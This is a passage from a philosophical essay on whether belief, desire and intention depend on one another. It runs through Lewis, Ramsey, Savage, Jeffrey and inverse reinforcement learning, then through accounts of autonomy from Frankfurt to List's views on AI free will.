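Belief is then X, desire is Y and intention is Z. The definition uses words like "fact", "outcome" and "cause", but no mental ones. It doesn't need a separate clause for each thing a person might believe, because Lewis treated belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers. If brain scientists found which neural states play these three roles, it would follow by logic alone that those states are belief, desire and intention.

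The toy theory makes the concept of belief depend on the concept of desire, since the role of X can't be stated without mentioning Y. It doesn't follow that every believer has desires, because the second clause covers only what happens when a person is in both X and Y. Lewis allowed that the roles might be filled for a whole species at once. In that case, a woman who had lost every desire could still have many beliefs, because she would still be in the state that, in human beings, combines with desires to produce intentions.

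### Systems that almost fit

Suppose the detective has made one small mistake, and Y went to the attic at 11:37, not 11:17. Strictly speaking, his story is then true of nobody. Lewis thought that the names should still refer to the trio that fits the story best, as long as it fits well enough and no other trio fits equally well. He called such a trio a near-realisation, and admitted that the notion is "hard to analyze, but easy to understand". When nothing fits well enough, the terms name nothing, as happened with "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

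Lewis allowed for errors in everyday psychology by requiring only that most of the platitudes be true. For the toy theory this means two out of three, so the theory becomes "1 and 2, or 1 and 3, or 2 and 3". A program that takes in facts and turns its goals and information into plans fails the third clause if its operators reject nearly all the plans, because the plans then hardly ever lead to action. It still counts as having beliefs, desires and intentions. A longer list would allow more exceptions. A system that satisfied 34 platitudes out of 40, failing only those about hunger and tiredness, would presumably count as having all three attitudes.

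If a system can fail any one clause and still have beliefs, the clause connecting belief with desire isn't essential to belief. A theorist can make it essential by listing it as a strict requirement. Lewis discussed a parallel case, the platitude that nobody believes she is in pain unless she is. If that platitude is a strict requirement, no state that ever occurs without pain can be the belief that one is in pain. If it is one platitude among many, there can be exceptions. Lewis neither endorsed nor rejected the strict version. A theorist can therefore use his method to state attitude holism, but the method provides no argument for it.

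Lewis said that on his account the mental terms "stand or fall together". This matters most for a system that fits only what the theory says about belief, such as a Weather Watcher with no hopes. Facts in plain view put it in X, but it is never in a state that plays the role of desire or intention. On one reading, it fails the second and third clauses and so comes nowhere near realising the theory. On another, it satisfies them trivially because their conditions are never met. But then countless idle states would serve equally well as Y and Z, so no unique trio of states realises the theory.

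Lewis considered a similar case in his country-house story. Suppose the story turned out to be true both of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of Green, Peacock and Scarlet. He was inclined to say that none of the three names would then name anyone, not even "Y", though Peacock comes second in both trios. By the same rule, the Weather Watcher believes nothing. The guests might reasonably answer that Y, at least, is Peacock, and an atomist can likewise say that the Watcher's one working state is belief, whatever the other two terms name. The logic is compatible with either rule. Lewis concludes that either all the terms name something or none do because he requires the whole list to be unique, and an atomist can accept everything else in his method.

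### An umbrella and two unknowns

The platitudes leave out how strongly people believe and want things, although choices depend on both. Suppose a walker takes an umbrella whenever

p × h > c

where p is the probability she gives to rain, h is the harm of getting wet and c is the nuisance of carrying the umbrella. Let c be 1. Ann thinks that rain is as likely as not and minds getting wet moderately, so p = 0.5 and h = 4. Bea thinks rain is unlikely but is wearing silk, so p = 0.1 and h = 20. For both of them p × h is 2, and both take umbrellas.

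If an observer made the umbrellas heavier, Ann and Bea would both leave them at home once c reached 2. The observer would learn only that p × h = 2, which fits any probability above zero as long as h = 2/p. Davidson's interpreter has the same problem separating what a speaker means from what the speaker believes.

Ramsey's solution, from his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, begins by looking for a proposition that the person believes to degree one half. It should be "ethically neutral", meaning that she doesn't care in itself whether it is true. Let E be such a proposition, q the probability she gives it, and X and Y two prizes, of which she prefers X. Offer her X if E is true and Y if it is false, or else the reverse. If she has no preference between the two offers, then:

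q·u(X) + (1 − q)·u(Y) = q·u(Y) + (1 − q)·u(X)

which simplifies to

(2q − 1) × (u(X) − u(Y)) = 0

Since she prefers X to Y, the second bracket isn't zero, so q must be one half. The observer has found her degree of belief without knowing how much she wants either prize.

For most people, "this coin will land heads" will do as E, so the observer can use a coin to tell Ann from Bea. He first finds a burden exactly twice as bad as carrying the umbrella, which is one where the walker doesn't care whether she carries the umbrella for certain or tosses the coin to decide between that burden and nothing. By repeating this step, he can build a scale. He then replaces the rain with a friend who has a garden hose and will soak the walker if the coin lands heads. To escape this threat, Ann would accept any burden up to ½ × 4 = 2, and Bea any burden up to ½ × 20 = 10. The observer doubles these limits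 to find that h is 4 for Ann and 20 for Bea. Since p × h was 2 for each of them, he can work out that Ann's p is 0.5 and Bea's is 0.1.

So an observer who can offer the right gambles can use behaviour to separate belief from desire. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* gives a later theorem that keeps Ramsey's approach but does without ethically neutral propositions. The garden hose example, though, relies on a different kind of assumption, that a soaking is equally bad whether or not it rains.

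### When the stakes depend on the facts

Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 is the best-known general version of Ramsey's idea. In Savage's theory an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* is going for a stroll without an umbrella, which results in a miserable wet stroll if it rains and a very comfortable one if it doesn't. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among all such acts satisfy his axioms, then exactly one probability function P fits them, together with a utility function u that is fixed except for its zero and unit. She prefers whichever act f has the higher expected utility:

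U(f) = the sum, over all states s, of u(f(s)) × P(s)

This seems to recover both a person's beliefs and her desires from her preferences alone. But P is unique only if an outcome has the same utility in every state. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains that Savage's axioms don't guarantee this, because they rule out only some of the ways in which utility can vary with the state. Take any other probability function Q that gives every state some chance, and multiply the utilities in each state by P(s)/Q(s). Then:

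Q(s) × [P(s)/Q(s)] × u(f(s)) = P(s) × u(f(s))

Every act keeps its expected utility, so the person makes all the same choices. Ann and Bea differed in the same way, with a lower probability making up for a greater harm. The problem affects even Ramsey's probability of one half, because in Baccelli's example the indifference that seemed to show that q = ½ fits q = ⅓ just as well, if every prize is worth twice as much when E is true as when it is false.

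Someone betting on a coin toss would hardly value a dollar more after heads than after tails, but people often do have a stake in the facts they bet on. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives the example of a man who is completely paralysed by a neurological disease and may or may not recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she loves him and would rather have money to spend in his company. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her if he recovers, the same indifference means she puts his chances at only 82%, and if it is worth nine times as much, at 50%. Savage knew of the problem and wrote to the mathematician Robert Aumann, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

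Tsakas's remedy is to ask the wife about something related that she has no stake in. Suppose the husband may be in a trial of a new drug, where she knows that he has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which of the two he got, so her bets on that question will reveal her beliefs. Say those bets show that she would give a 60% chance that he had the drug if he recovered, and 20% if he didn't. Let r be her overall probability that he recovers. Then:

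0.6r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.5

so r is 0.75. By the rules of probability, her estimate of his chances without the drug is (0.4 × 0.75)/0.5, or 60%. The observer still has to assume something about what she wants, but it is much easier to believe that she doesn't care which pill cured her husband than that she doesn't care whether he is cured.

Other decision theorists have drawn more drastic conclusions. Jacques Drèze looked for beliefs in cases where people can influence the event. Robert Nau concluded that we have to take true probabilities as basic and learn them from what people say. Baccelli argues that, under certain assumptions, choices can reveal beliefs even when people have no influence over events, and that the problem is less severe for some rivals of expected utility theory. None of these proposals recovers beliefs from choices alone, without any assumption about what the person wants.

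### One set of preferences, several minds

Savage also required people to have preferences among very strange acts. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a gamble on which tomorrow will be fine if a coin lands heads. Coins don't control the weather, so anyone asked about this gamble has to imagine a world that works differently. Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, avoids such gambles. People simply have preferences about which propositions are true, and the utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. For two propositions A and B that can't both be true:

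U(A or B) = [P(A)·U(A) + P(B)·U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

This theory supports one of the links between the attitudes, the dependence of desire on belief. Savage's example of an outcome was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome points out that a swimmer might get cramp and even drown, so how much she wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks these things are. In Bolker's version of the theory, every proposition divides into more specific possibilities in this way, so no desire is independent of belief. Perhaps one could want a complete possible world, with every detail settled, for its own sake whatever one believed, and Broome takes this suggestion seriously. The argument also assumes that the creature thinks about consequences, so it does not apply to a craving for sugar in a creature that never does.

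Jeffrey's theory pays for its realism by fixing beliefs and desires less tightly. If P and U fit someone's preferences, then so do the following P′ and U′:

P′(A) = P(A) × (c·U(A) + d)

U′(A) = (a·U(A) + b) / (c·U(A) + d)

The numbers a, b, c and d must meet three conditions. The quantity ad − bc must be greater than zero, so that the order of preference stays the same. For a proposition T that is certain to be true, c·U(T) + d must equal 1, so that T keeps its probability of 1. And c·U(A) + d must be greater than zero for every proposition A in the ordering, so that no probability becomes zero or negative. Bolker proved that no other pairs fit the ordering.

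Suppose a man gives equal probability to rain and to dry weather tomorrow, with a utility of −1 for rain and 1 for dry, and that all his utilities lie between −1.5 and 1.5. T then has a utility of 0, so d must be 1. Setting a = 1 and b = 0, and trying different values of c, gives three accounts of the same man:

| | Probability of rain | Probability of dry | Utility of rain | Utility of dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
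| c = 0 | ½ | ½ | −1 | 1 |
| c = ½ | ¼ | ¾ | −2 | ⅔ |
| c = −½ | ¾ | ¼ | −⅔ | 2 |

Each row fits all his preferences, although the rows differ even in which kind of weather he thinks is more likely. In every row, the probability of rain times its utility is −½.

The ambiguity disappears if his utilities have no upper or lower limit, since c must then be zero. Broome notes that nobody has described such preferences intuitively, and that preferences with no best or worst item can still have bounded utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two further ways to restore uniqueness. Richard Bradley added preferences about conditional propositions, of the form "if this, then that". James Joyce thought Jeffrey's theory was right not to extract a unique set of beliefs from preferences, and pointed out that one can add separate conditions on which things the person thinks more likely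 than others. His approach treats comparisons of likelihood as facts about people in their own right, which suits an atomist very well.

### Inferring goals without assuming rationality

All these theorems assume that people choose well by their own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without this assumption. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program estimates a reward function from a person's behaviour. The reward function represents what the person wants by giving a score to every action in every situation.

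They divided an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which takes any reward function and produces a policy, a rule saying what to do in each situation. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the observed policy π if

p(R) = π

They assumed that the observer already knows the whole policy and exactly how the environment works, which makes her task as easy as possible. They then proved that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward. Complete knowledge of what someone would do therefore rules out no goals unless the observer also makes assumptions about the planner.

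Some of the pairs that fit are absurd. Take a woman who reliably carries an umbrella when the sky is grey. The sensible explanation, (p, R), is that she wants to stay dry and plans fairly well, but at least four others fit her behaviour equally well:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | She follows a fixed rule that ignores goals |
| At each moment, to do exactly what she does | She takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward |
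| At each moment, to avoid doing exactly what she does | She takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward |
| To get wet, and in general the opposite of what she seems to want (−R) | She plans for any goal as a sensible person would plan for its opposite (−p) |

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't pick out the sensible one. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair. In any reasonable programming language, the first three explanations in the table are among the simplest that fit, because a few extra lines of code can build each of them from the policy. They also conjectured, with good reasons but no proof, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than these three, because it has to include details such as exactly how far irrelevant numbers sway a shopper, and why they sway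 her more over chocolate than over wine. Even if the conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to decide whether the woman wants to be dry or wet, because the fourth explanation only adds two minus signs to the sensible one and so is about as simple.

The planner covers beliefs and everything else that turns goals into action, so the theorem isn't strictly about belief and desire. But the last row of the table is easy to restate in those terms. A woman who wanted to get wet and believed that umbrellas attract rain would carry an umbrella too.

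Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that observers need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observers can't learn these from behaviour alone. People agree fairly often about one another's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions. Davidson's principle of charity is one such assumption. An interpretationist can therefore accept the theorem, but has to say that charity is part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. That claim was already the disputed step in Davidson's argument.

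### How far assumptions narrow things down

Later work has measured how much ambiguity remains under particular assumptions. Suppose that the agent plans well, and that the observer knows both how actions change the world and how heavily the agent discounts the future. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem, drawn from econometrics and machine learning, on which behaviour still can't distinguish a reward function r from r′, where:

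r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β × (the expected value of Φ in the next situation)

Here s is a situation, a is an action, β is the discount factor and Φ is any bounded function of the situation. It is as if someone paid the agent a bonus for each situation it reached, but charged it in advance for the next bonus. Over a whole lifetime the bonuses and charges cancel out, except for the first bonus, which no choice can affect. No amount of extra data of the same kind would help.

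Counting the unknowns also shows that how often an agent chooses each action isn't enough to determine its rewards. With ten situations and three possible actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. But the observer can learn only 20 independent numbers from the choice frequencies, because the frequencies in each situation must add up to one. The observer has to assume the other ten constraints. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers can recover rewards by assuming, among other things, that people's beliefs about the results of their actions match the true probabilities.

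The same paper describes a study of professional tennis players that made the opposite assumption. The researchers assumed, reasonably, that a server wants to win the game and gets nothing for losing it. With the reward fixed, and some restrictions on the form the servers' beliefs could take, they could work out how the servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. The observer of Ann and Bea could do the same if he already knew how much they minded getting wet.

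*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and describes research that starts from tasks where people's goals are known. One study estimated drivers' skill by assuming they didn't want to hit obstacles. A model of how people plan, learned from such tasks, can help to infer their goals in other tasks if they plan the same way there. But when the model is wrong, the inferred goals can be badly wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly how much ambiguity remains under several popular models of behaviour, and which errors in the models do no harm. It concludes that removing all the ambiguity is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

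*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how far an agent's behaviour reveals its internal model of the world, which is closer to belief than to desire. Behaviour only partly fixes this model too, so the paper considers which actions remain possible in new conditions across all the models the agent might have. This is useful because someone who needs to predict what a machine will do may not have to settle what it believes. Researchers who infer a language model's preferences from its choices, however, do have to establish or assume something about its beliefs.

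### The walker who minds nothing

A third walker, Carla, doesn't care what happens to her. For her h is 0, so p × h is 0 whatever she thinks about the rain, and she never takes an umbrella. An observer who sees only her choices can't discover p. One of Savage's axioms excludes people like Carla by requiring everyone to prefer at least one thing to another. But she may have read the forecast, and it would be odd to say that she has no opinion about the rain because she is indifferent to what happens to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Eriksson and Hájek, says that even if nobody is indifferent to everything, a definition of belief shouldn't rule out such a person finding some things more likely than others.

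Under Savage's definition, a person thinks F is at least as likely as E if she is at least as willing to stake a prize on F as on E. Carla is equally willing to stake anything on anything, so the definition, taken literally, implies that she thinks a contradiction is as likely as a truth of logic. It is much more plausible that bets don't reveal beliefs when the bettor doesn't care about the prize. A holist can reply that answering a question is also a choice, so Carla would have no reason to tell anyone what she thought of the forecast. That would make her beliefs even harder to discover, but it gives no reason to think she has none.

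Having beliefs and desires can't consist in satisfying Savage's axioms either, since many people who obviously have both violate the axioms. In a version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. The same people prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34, with nothing on the rest. The only difference between the two choices is that 66 tickets pay $2,400 under both options in the first and nothing under both in the second, so no assignment of probabilities and utilities fits both preferences. Lewis's idea of near-realisation accounts for these people better than Savage's theorem does, because they fit closely enough to count.

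A degree of belief could also be understood as only a number in the model that best fits a person's choices. Tsakas assumes that people have actual beliefs that an observer can find, but he notes that his analysis also works if belief is a parameter with meaning only within the model. If belief is only such a parameter, it does require desire, because a probability exists only as part of a pair with a utility. But this view also implies that when several pairs fit the choices equally well, there is no fact about which is right. The man in Jeffrey's theory would then have no opinion about whether rain was more likely than not, even if he told everyone that it was.

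## What accounts of autonomy take from belief, desire and intention

An observer who uses Ramsey's or Savage's method treats all of a person's preferences alike. Suppose one addict hates his craving and another has never thought about his, but both choose the drug over everything else on offer. The observer will credit them with the same strong desire. Yet most people would say that the addict who hates his craving isn't running his own life when he gives in to it. Theories of autonomy offer explanations for this in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. They differ on which of these matters most, and therefore on what a creature needs in order to be autonomous.

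### Taking sides among one's desires

Harry Frankfurt described these two addicts in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). His explanation relies on what he calls second-order desires, which are desires about other desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to have a desire for the drug, because he thinks he would help them more if he knew what craving was like, and still be determined never to take it. Someone with a second-order volition also wants a particular desire to be the one he acts on.

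The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own moved him, even though the craving is his. The wanton addict may feel the same conflict, but he doesn't care which desire wins. Frankfurt uses "wanton" for anyone who has desires but no second-order volitions. There could also be a willing addict, who is delighted with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. He couldn't resist the drug if he tried, but Frankfurt holds that he takes it freely, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on.

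This account requires desires and also beliefs, or something close to them, since nobody can side with one desire over another if he is unaware of them, and Frankfurt says that only a rational creature can be critically aware of its own will. It doesn't require intentions about the future. Frankfurt distinguishes the desire that moves someone from what he intends, because a person with a settled intention may still give in to a stronger desire. Some people who want to be kind act kindly without forethought or self-control, and Frankfurt counts them as free too.

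In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson objected that second-order volitions are only more desires. A person could care as little about conflicts among his second-order desires as Frankfurt's wanton cares about conflicts among his cravings, and adding third-order desires would only raise the same problem again. Frankfurt had already answered that a person can stop this regress by identifying "decisively" with a desire, after which no further question arises. Watson replied that this is either arbitrary or an admission that the commitment matters and the order of the desires doesn't. He seems to be right. A commitment that settles a question looks more like a judgement or an intention than a desire, so Frankfurt's account may need one of those in addition to desires.

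### Values and policies

Watson's alternative separates wanting from valuing. A woman may have a sudden urge to drown her crying child in the bath, and a losing squash player may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Both see no value in the act, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Watson defines a person's values as the principles and ends that the person, when calm and not self-deceived, would describe as those of a good and defensible life. These values, together with the person's factual beliefs and estimates of probability, yield a judgement about what to do. A person is a free agent to the extent that such judgements move them.

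Watson explained the role of belief by comparing two views of practical reasoning. On the view he traced to David Hume, reason takes a person's values as given and works out which action serves them best. On Plato's view, which Watson roughly follows, reason also determines what has value. Watson's account therefore requires beliefs about which action best serves a person's values, and if judging something good is a kind of believing, having those values requires belief too.

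Whether the account needs desire depends on how broadly one uses the word. Watson holds that valuing something includes wanting it, since a supposed value that never inclined someone to act wouldn't really be theirs. But a free agent needs no appetites or passions. Watson's example of a perfectly free agent is God as traditionally conceived, whose only motive is his own judgement of what is good. Animals, as people normally think of them, act only from appetite and passion and have no values. Human beings have both values and appetites, and are only partly free. But they couldn't lose their appetites and still value all the same things. Somebody who had never felt hunger, for example, couldn't fully understand why other people value a good dinner.

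A person's values can also fail to settle what to do. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man in wartime France who must choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight with the Free French. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) supposes that the man can't compare the values behind the two options. He decides to stay, then changes his mind and decides to fight. Each time he acts on something he values, so he governs himself at each moment. But his later choice isn't connected to his earlier one, and Bratman concludes that he governs himself less well over time, a loss that neither Frankfurt's nor Watson's account identifies.

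Bratman's theory of intention treats plans as ways of settling questions in advance, so he builds self-government largely out of plans. A person governs herself at a given time if her practical standpoint guides what she thinks and does. In a creature that plans, this standpoint includes policies about how much weight to give various considerations. A manager might have a policy of ignoring her irritation when she decides whom to promote. De Mello Ribeiro (2022), in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, notes that these higher-order policies are subject to rational demands for consistency. That may be why they have an authority that an extra desire lacks. People can want incompatible things without making a mistake, but someone whose policies conflict has to revise one of them.

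Governing oneself over time requires governing oneself at each relevant moment and connecting those moments in the right way, so controlling one's own future behaviour isn't enough. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. Bratman says that Ulysses managed himself successfully but didn't govern himself over time, because the ropes determined what he did once the sirens called.

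To explain what counts as the right way, Bratman compares one person at different times with several people acting together. Suppose a woman decides in the morning how she will answer difficult questions at an interview that evening. In the morning she intends to act through the intention she will have in the evening, and in the evening she intends to follow through on the morning's plan. She intends the details she works out at each time to fit together. She also expects the plan to survive until the evening and to work if it does. Two people who paint a house together have similar intentions and expectations about each other. Bratman says the parallel is only partial, because nothing she does in the evening can affect what she thought in the morning. But it shows that an account based on plans draws heavily on belief, since several of its conditions are beliefs about what the planner will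 intend and do.

### Where the attitudes came from

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the state conditions people to want the lives it gives them. These people might also want to act on those desires, value what they get and plan accordingly. Watson raised the example against Frankfurt in his introduction to *Free Will*, and admitted in a note that it is equally a problem for his own account.

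Alfred Mele worked out a more detailed case in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), in which Beth, a gifted philosopher, works less hard than a colleague. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth the colleague's values. Beth now puts philosophy above almost everything else and approves of this on reflection. The two women have the same priorities, organized in the same way. Mele held that only the colleague is autonomous in living for philosophy, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to assess and revise her values.

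John Christman gave more weight to what the person thinks of how her desire developed. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he proposed that a desire is autonomous only if the person didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Beth would presumably have objected to the brainwashing. Christman also required that nothing had impaired her ability to reflect, since a thorough brainwasher would also make her approve of the brainwashing.

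Frankfurt was willing to accept the opposite verdict. He imagined someone deliberately turning a man into a willing addict, and thought that both may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. He compared them to two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment. Each is fully, though not solely, responsible for turning it on.

If Mele and Christman are right, no combination of beliefs, desires and intentions is sufficient for self-government, because Beth and her colleague could share all the relevant ones and differ only in their pasts. Historical accounts still require these attitudes, because an agent must have desires or values for their history to matter.

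The table shows how much of each account remains without one of the attitudes. The last column covers only intentions for the future, because all these accounts assume that self-governing people act intentionally.

| What makes a person self-governing | Without belief | Without desire | Without intentions for the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on the desire she wants to act on | Nothing, since she can't take sides among desires she is unaware of | Nothing | Nearly everything |
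| Acting on her values | Nothing, since values alone don't tell her what to do here and now | Nothing if valuing counts as desire, but nearly everything if only appetites and passions do | Nearly everything |
| Following her own plans and policies | Nothing, since planning depends on expectations | Perhaps policies about duty | At most, guidance by her values from moment to moment |
| Having desires or values with the right history | Very little, since she can't assess how she came to have them | Nothing, unless values can exist without desire | Nearly everything |

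Every account of autonomy requires belief in some sense of the word, which is not true of desire or intention. Whether an account requires desire depends mostly on whether duty and judgements of value count as kinds of desire, which is a dispute about desire rather than autonomy.

### Can anything believe, want or intend without governing itself?

Christine Korsgaard made the best-known argument that action itself requires autonomy. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argued that a movement counts as a person's action only if it comes from her as a whole, not just from something in her. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease starts inside the patient, but it isn't something she does. Korsgaard thought that human beings achieve this kind of unity by governing themselves according to principles. If so, anyone who acts with an intention is to some degree autonomous.

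People do bad and foolish things and are responsible for them. Fritz McDonald argues that Korsgaard's approach doesn't adequately allow for this, and suggests that Kantians consider Frankfurt's account of responsibility instead. Korsgaard regarded bad actions as defective actions, so on her view a thief still acts, but with less unity than he should. This reply weakens the link between action and self-government, because if a poorly unified person can act, acting takes only a little of it. Korsgaard also credited animals with a kind of autonomy, because she regarded their instincts as laws of their own nature. In that sense a spider is autonomous, although it has no view about which of its desires to act on.

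A similar argument concerns belief. An engineer who is asked whether she believes the fault is in the date parser normally thinks about the parser, not herself. Richard Moran argued in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that people often know what they believe in this way, by making up their minds about the facts. Pamela Hieronymi holds that believing something involves having settled whether it is so, which is why others can ask the believer for her reasons. Nobody can believe that the parser works just because someone offers her money to, since the money has no bearing on whether it works. John McDowell treats judgement as an exercise of freedom, and Matthew Boyle describes believing as itself an activity of reason, not just a product of one. On these views, believers determine for themselves what they believe, so belief involves a kind of self-determination.

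These views describe ordinary adult belief well, but not every belief fits. Suppose a therapist convinces a man, by pointing to his behaviour, that he believes his brother betrayed him. Yet whenever the man considers the evidence, he concludes that his brother didn't. He has a belief that he hasn't settled for himself and would disown. Moran recognised that people can be estranged from their own attitudes in this way. Boyle thinks that the beliefs of rational creatures differ in kind from those of animals, so his account doesn't imply that an animal must govern itself to believe something.

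People who determine their own beliefs may still not govern their own lives. Frankfurt stressed that a wanton, who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on, may have "rational faculties of a high order". A wanton addict can weigh evidence about where to buy the drug, correct his mistakes and give good reasons for each conclusion. He is as answerable for his beliefs as anyone else.

Desire doesn't require self-government either, if Frankfurt or Watson is even roughly right about animals and infants. Frankfurt counted all very young children and all nonhuman animals that have desires as wantons, and he thought some animals appear to deliberate and make decisions. A defender of Korsgaard could say that such creatures govern themselves in some minimal way, but a hungry baby's minimal self-government would not be the kind that the unwilling addict has lost.

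Intentions can also exist without self-government. The unwilling addict may arrange on Sunday to meet his dealer on Tuesday, set the money aside and turn down a conflicting invitation. These are real plans, though he loathes them. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), Bratman distinguishes acting purposively from reflecting and planning, and says that adult humans do all three. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his essays, *Structures of Agency*, identifies intentions and policies about one's own deliberation as the central idea in his treatment of autonomy. The addict's arrangements involve no such policies.

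Self-government therefore requires belief, desire in a broad sense and, on Bratman's account, intention, but none of these requires self-government, unless the term is used in a sense so weak that it applies even to spiders.

### Accounts made for machines

Engineers usually grade the autonomy of AI agents without requiring belief, desire or intention. Kevin Feng and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), distinguish five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat the level as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. Leonard Dung's agency profiles likewise score autonomy separately from abilities such as planning. Graded measures existed well before language models. In one scheme, by Barber and Martin, an agent has complete autonomy over a decision it makes alone, less over a shared decision as the group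 gets larger, and none if it only follows commands.

Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, report that scheme but prefer a stricter idea, that an autonomous agent generates its own goals. They define their terms in steps:

- An object is anything with at least one capability.
- An agent is an object with at least one goal.
- An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation.

In Luck and colleagues' framework, a knife is an object because it can cut. While somebody is using it to cut a steak, it is also that person's agent, because one can ascribe to it the goal of cutting the steak. A motivation is a standing source of goals. Greed, for instance, may lead someone to form the goal of robbing a bank, though greed itself doesn't specify a state of affairs to bring about. They write a motivation as ⟨m, v, b⟩, where m is its kind, v is its strength and b is true if the strength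 is fixed. A robot with ⟨hunger, 0.7, False⟩ has hunger at strength 0.7, which can rise as the robot goes without food and fall when it feeds.

On this definition, depending on others doesn't reduce autonomy. A researcher who needs help with a paper remains autonomous, and so does the colleague who refuses because helping wouldn't serve his own ends. An autonomous agent can even decide to put itself under another's authority. The definition requires much less of an agent's attitudes than the philosophers' accounts do. The agent needs something like desire and some stored knowledge of which goals serve which motivations, but it doesn't need values, second-order desires or policies, so Frankfurt's wanton would easily qualify.

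A designer can also write the motivations, and Luck and colleagues recommend this as a way to keep autonomous agents under control. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that the human origin of a system's goals limits its agency. Her example is a mental health monitoring app that overestimates the risk of self-harm when the evidence is ambiguous and advises the user to seek help. The app has learned to recognise warning signs that nobody listed, but its caution makes sense only because its designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. Popa accepts that an AI system may set its own goals, but argues that these are sub-goals of the ones its designers chose. She thinks animals differ because their goals can be explained by survival and reproduction.

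Popa's main concern is responsibility, and her argument gives a good reason to look beyond the app to the people who designed it. It is less convincing as an argument that a machine's goals can't be its own. Employees adopt goals from their employers, and children adopt many of theirs from their parents, but nobody concludes from this alone that these goals aren't their own. A goal's origin matters less than whether whoever adopts it can assess it and reject it for their own reasons, which is close to the capacity that Beth's brainwashers bypassed.

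Enactivism, a further tradition, separates autonomy from belief and desire. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, contrasts it with Davidson's view that agents must have beliefs, desires and intentions, and therefore language. Enactivists ask instead whether a system is a distinct individual that produces its own activity and regulates it by its own norms. A bacterium swims towards glucose, which is good for it, and continually rebuilds itself. A candle flame also persists by using up its surroundings, but it doesn't regulate itself to keep going. One obstacle for machines, Tomczyk reports, is that a designer decides where an artificial system begins and ends. Autonomy of this kind and the attitudes don't depend on each other, because a bacterium could be autonomous without believing or wanting anything.

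### Free will as the best explanation

Christian List's account is among the easiest for machines to satisfy. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that a system has free will if it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, has more than one course of action open to it, and does what it does because of those states. We can test whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether they figure in the best explanation of its behaviour. List treats being explicable in this way as evidence that something is an agent, whereas Dennett sometimes treated it as what makes something an agent.

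List argues that a computer can have options even though its exact state and program fix what it does next, because options belong to a coarser level of description. A description of what a self-driving car is trying to do and how it represents a junction, without the state of every circuit, leaves both stopping and driving on possible. Descriptions of people that omit the states of individual neurons likewise leave more than one action possible. He adds that explaining an action by beliefs and desires presupposes options, since it means explaining why the agent did one thing and not another.

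List requires that an explanation in terms of choice be clearly better than one without it, so that thermostats don't count as having free will. A chess computer fails this test because one can also describe it as a rule that turns each position on the board into the next. The test is reasonable as a rule of evidence, but it depends partly on what people find practical. If researchers found a simple mechanical explanation of a complex AI system, they would lose a reason to credit it with free will, even though the system hadn't changed.

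List's account ties autonomy more closely to belief and desire than any other philosophical account does. Anyone who agrees that beliefs and desires really explain what a machine does has accepted nearly everything List requires for free will. But this holds only for creatures that act. Strawson's Weather Watchers have beliefs and desires but no options, so they have no free will in List's sense. Free will in this sense also falls well short of self-government. List thinks it plausible that great apes have it, and he requires neither consciousness nor the capacity for moral responsibility.

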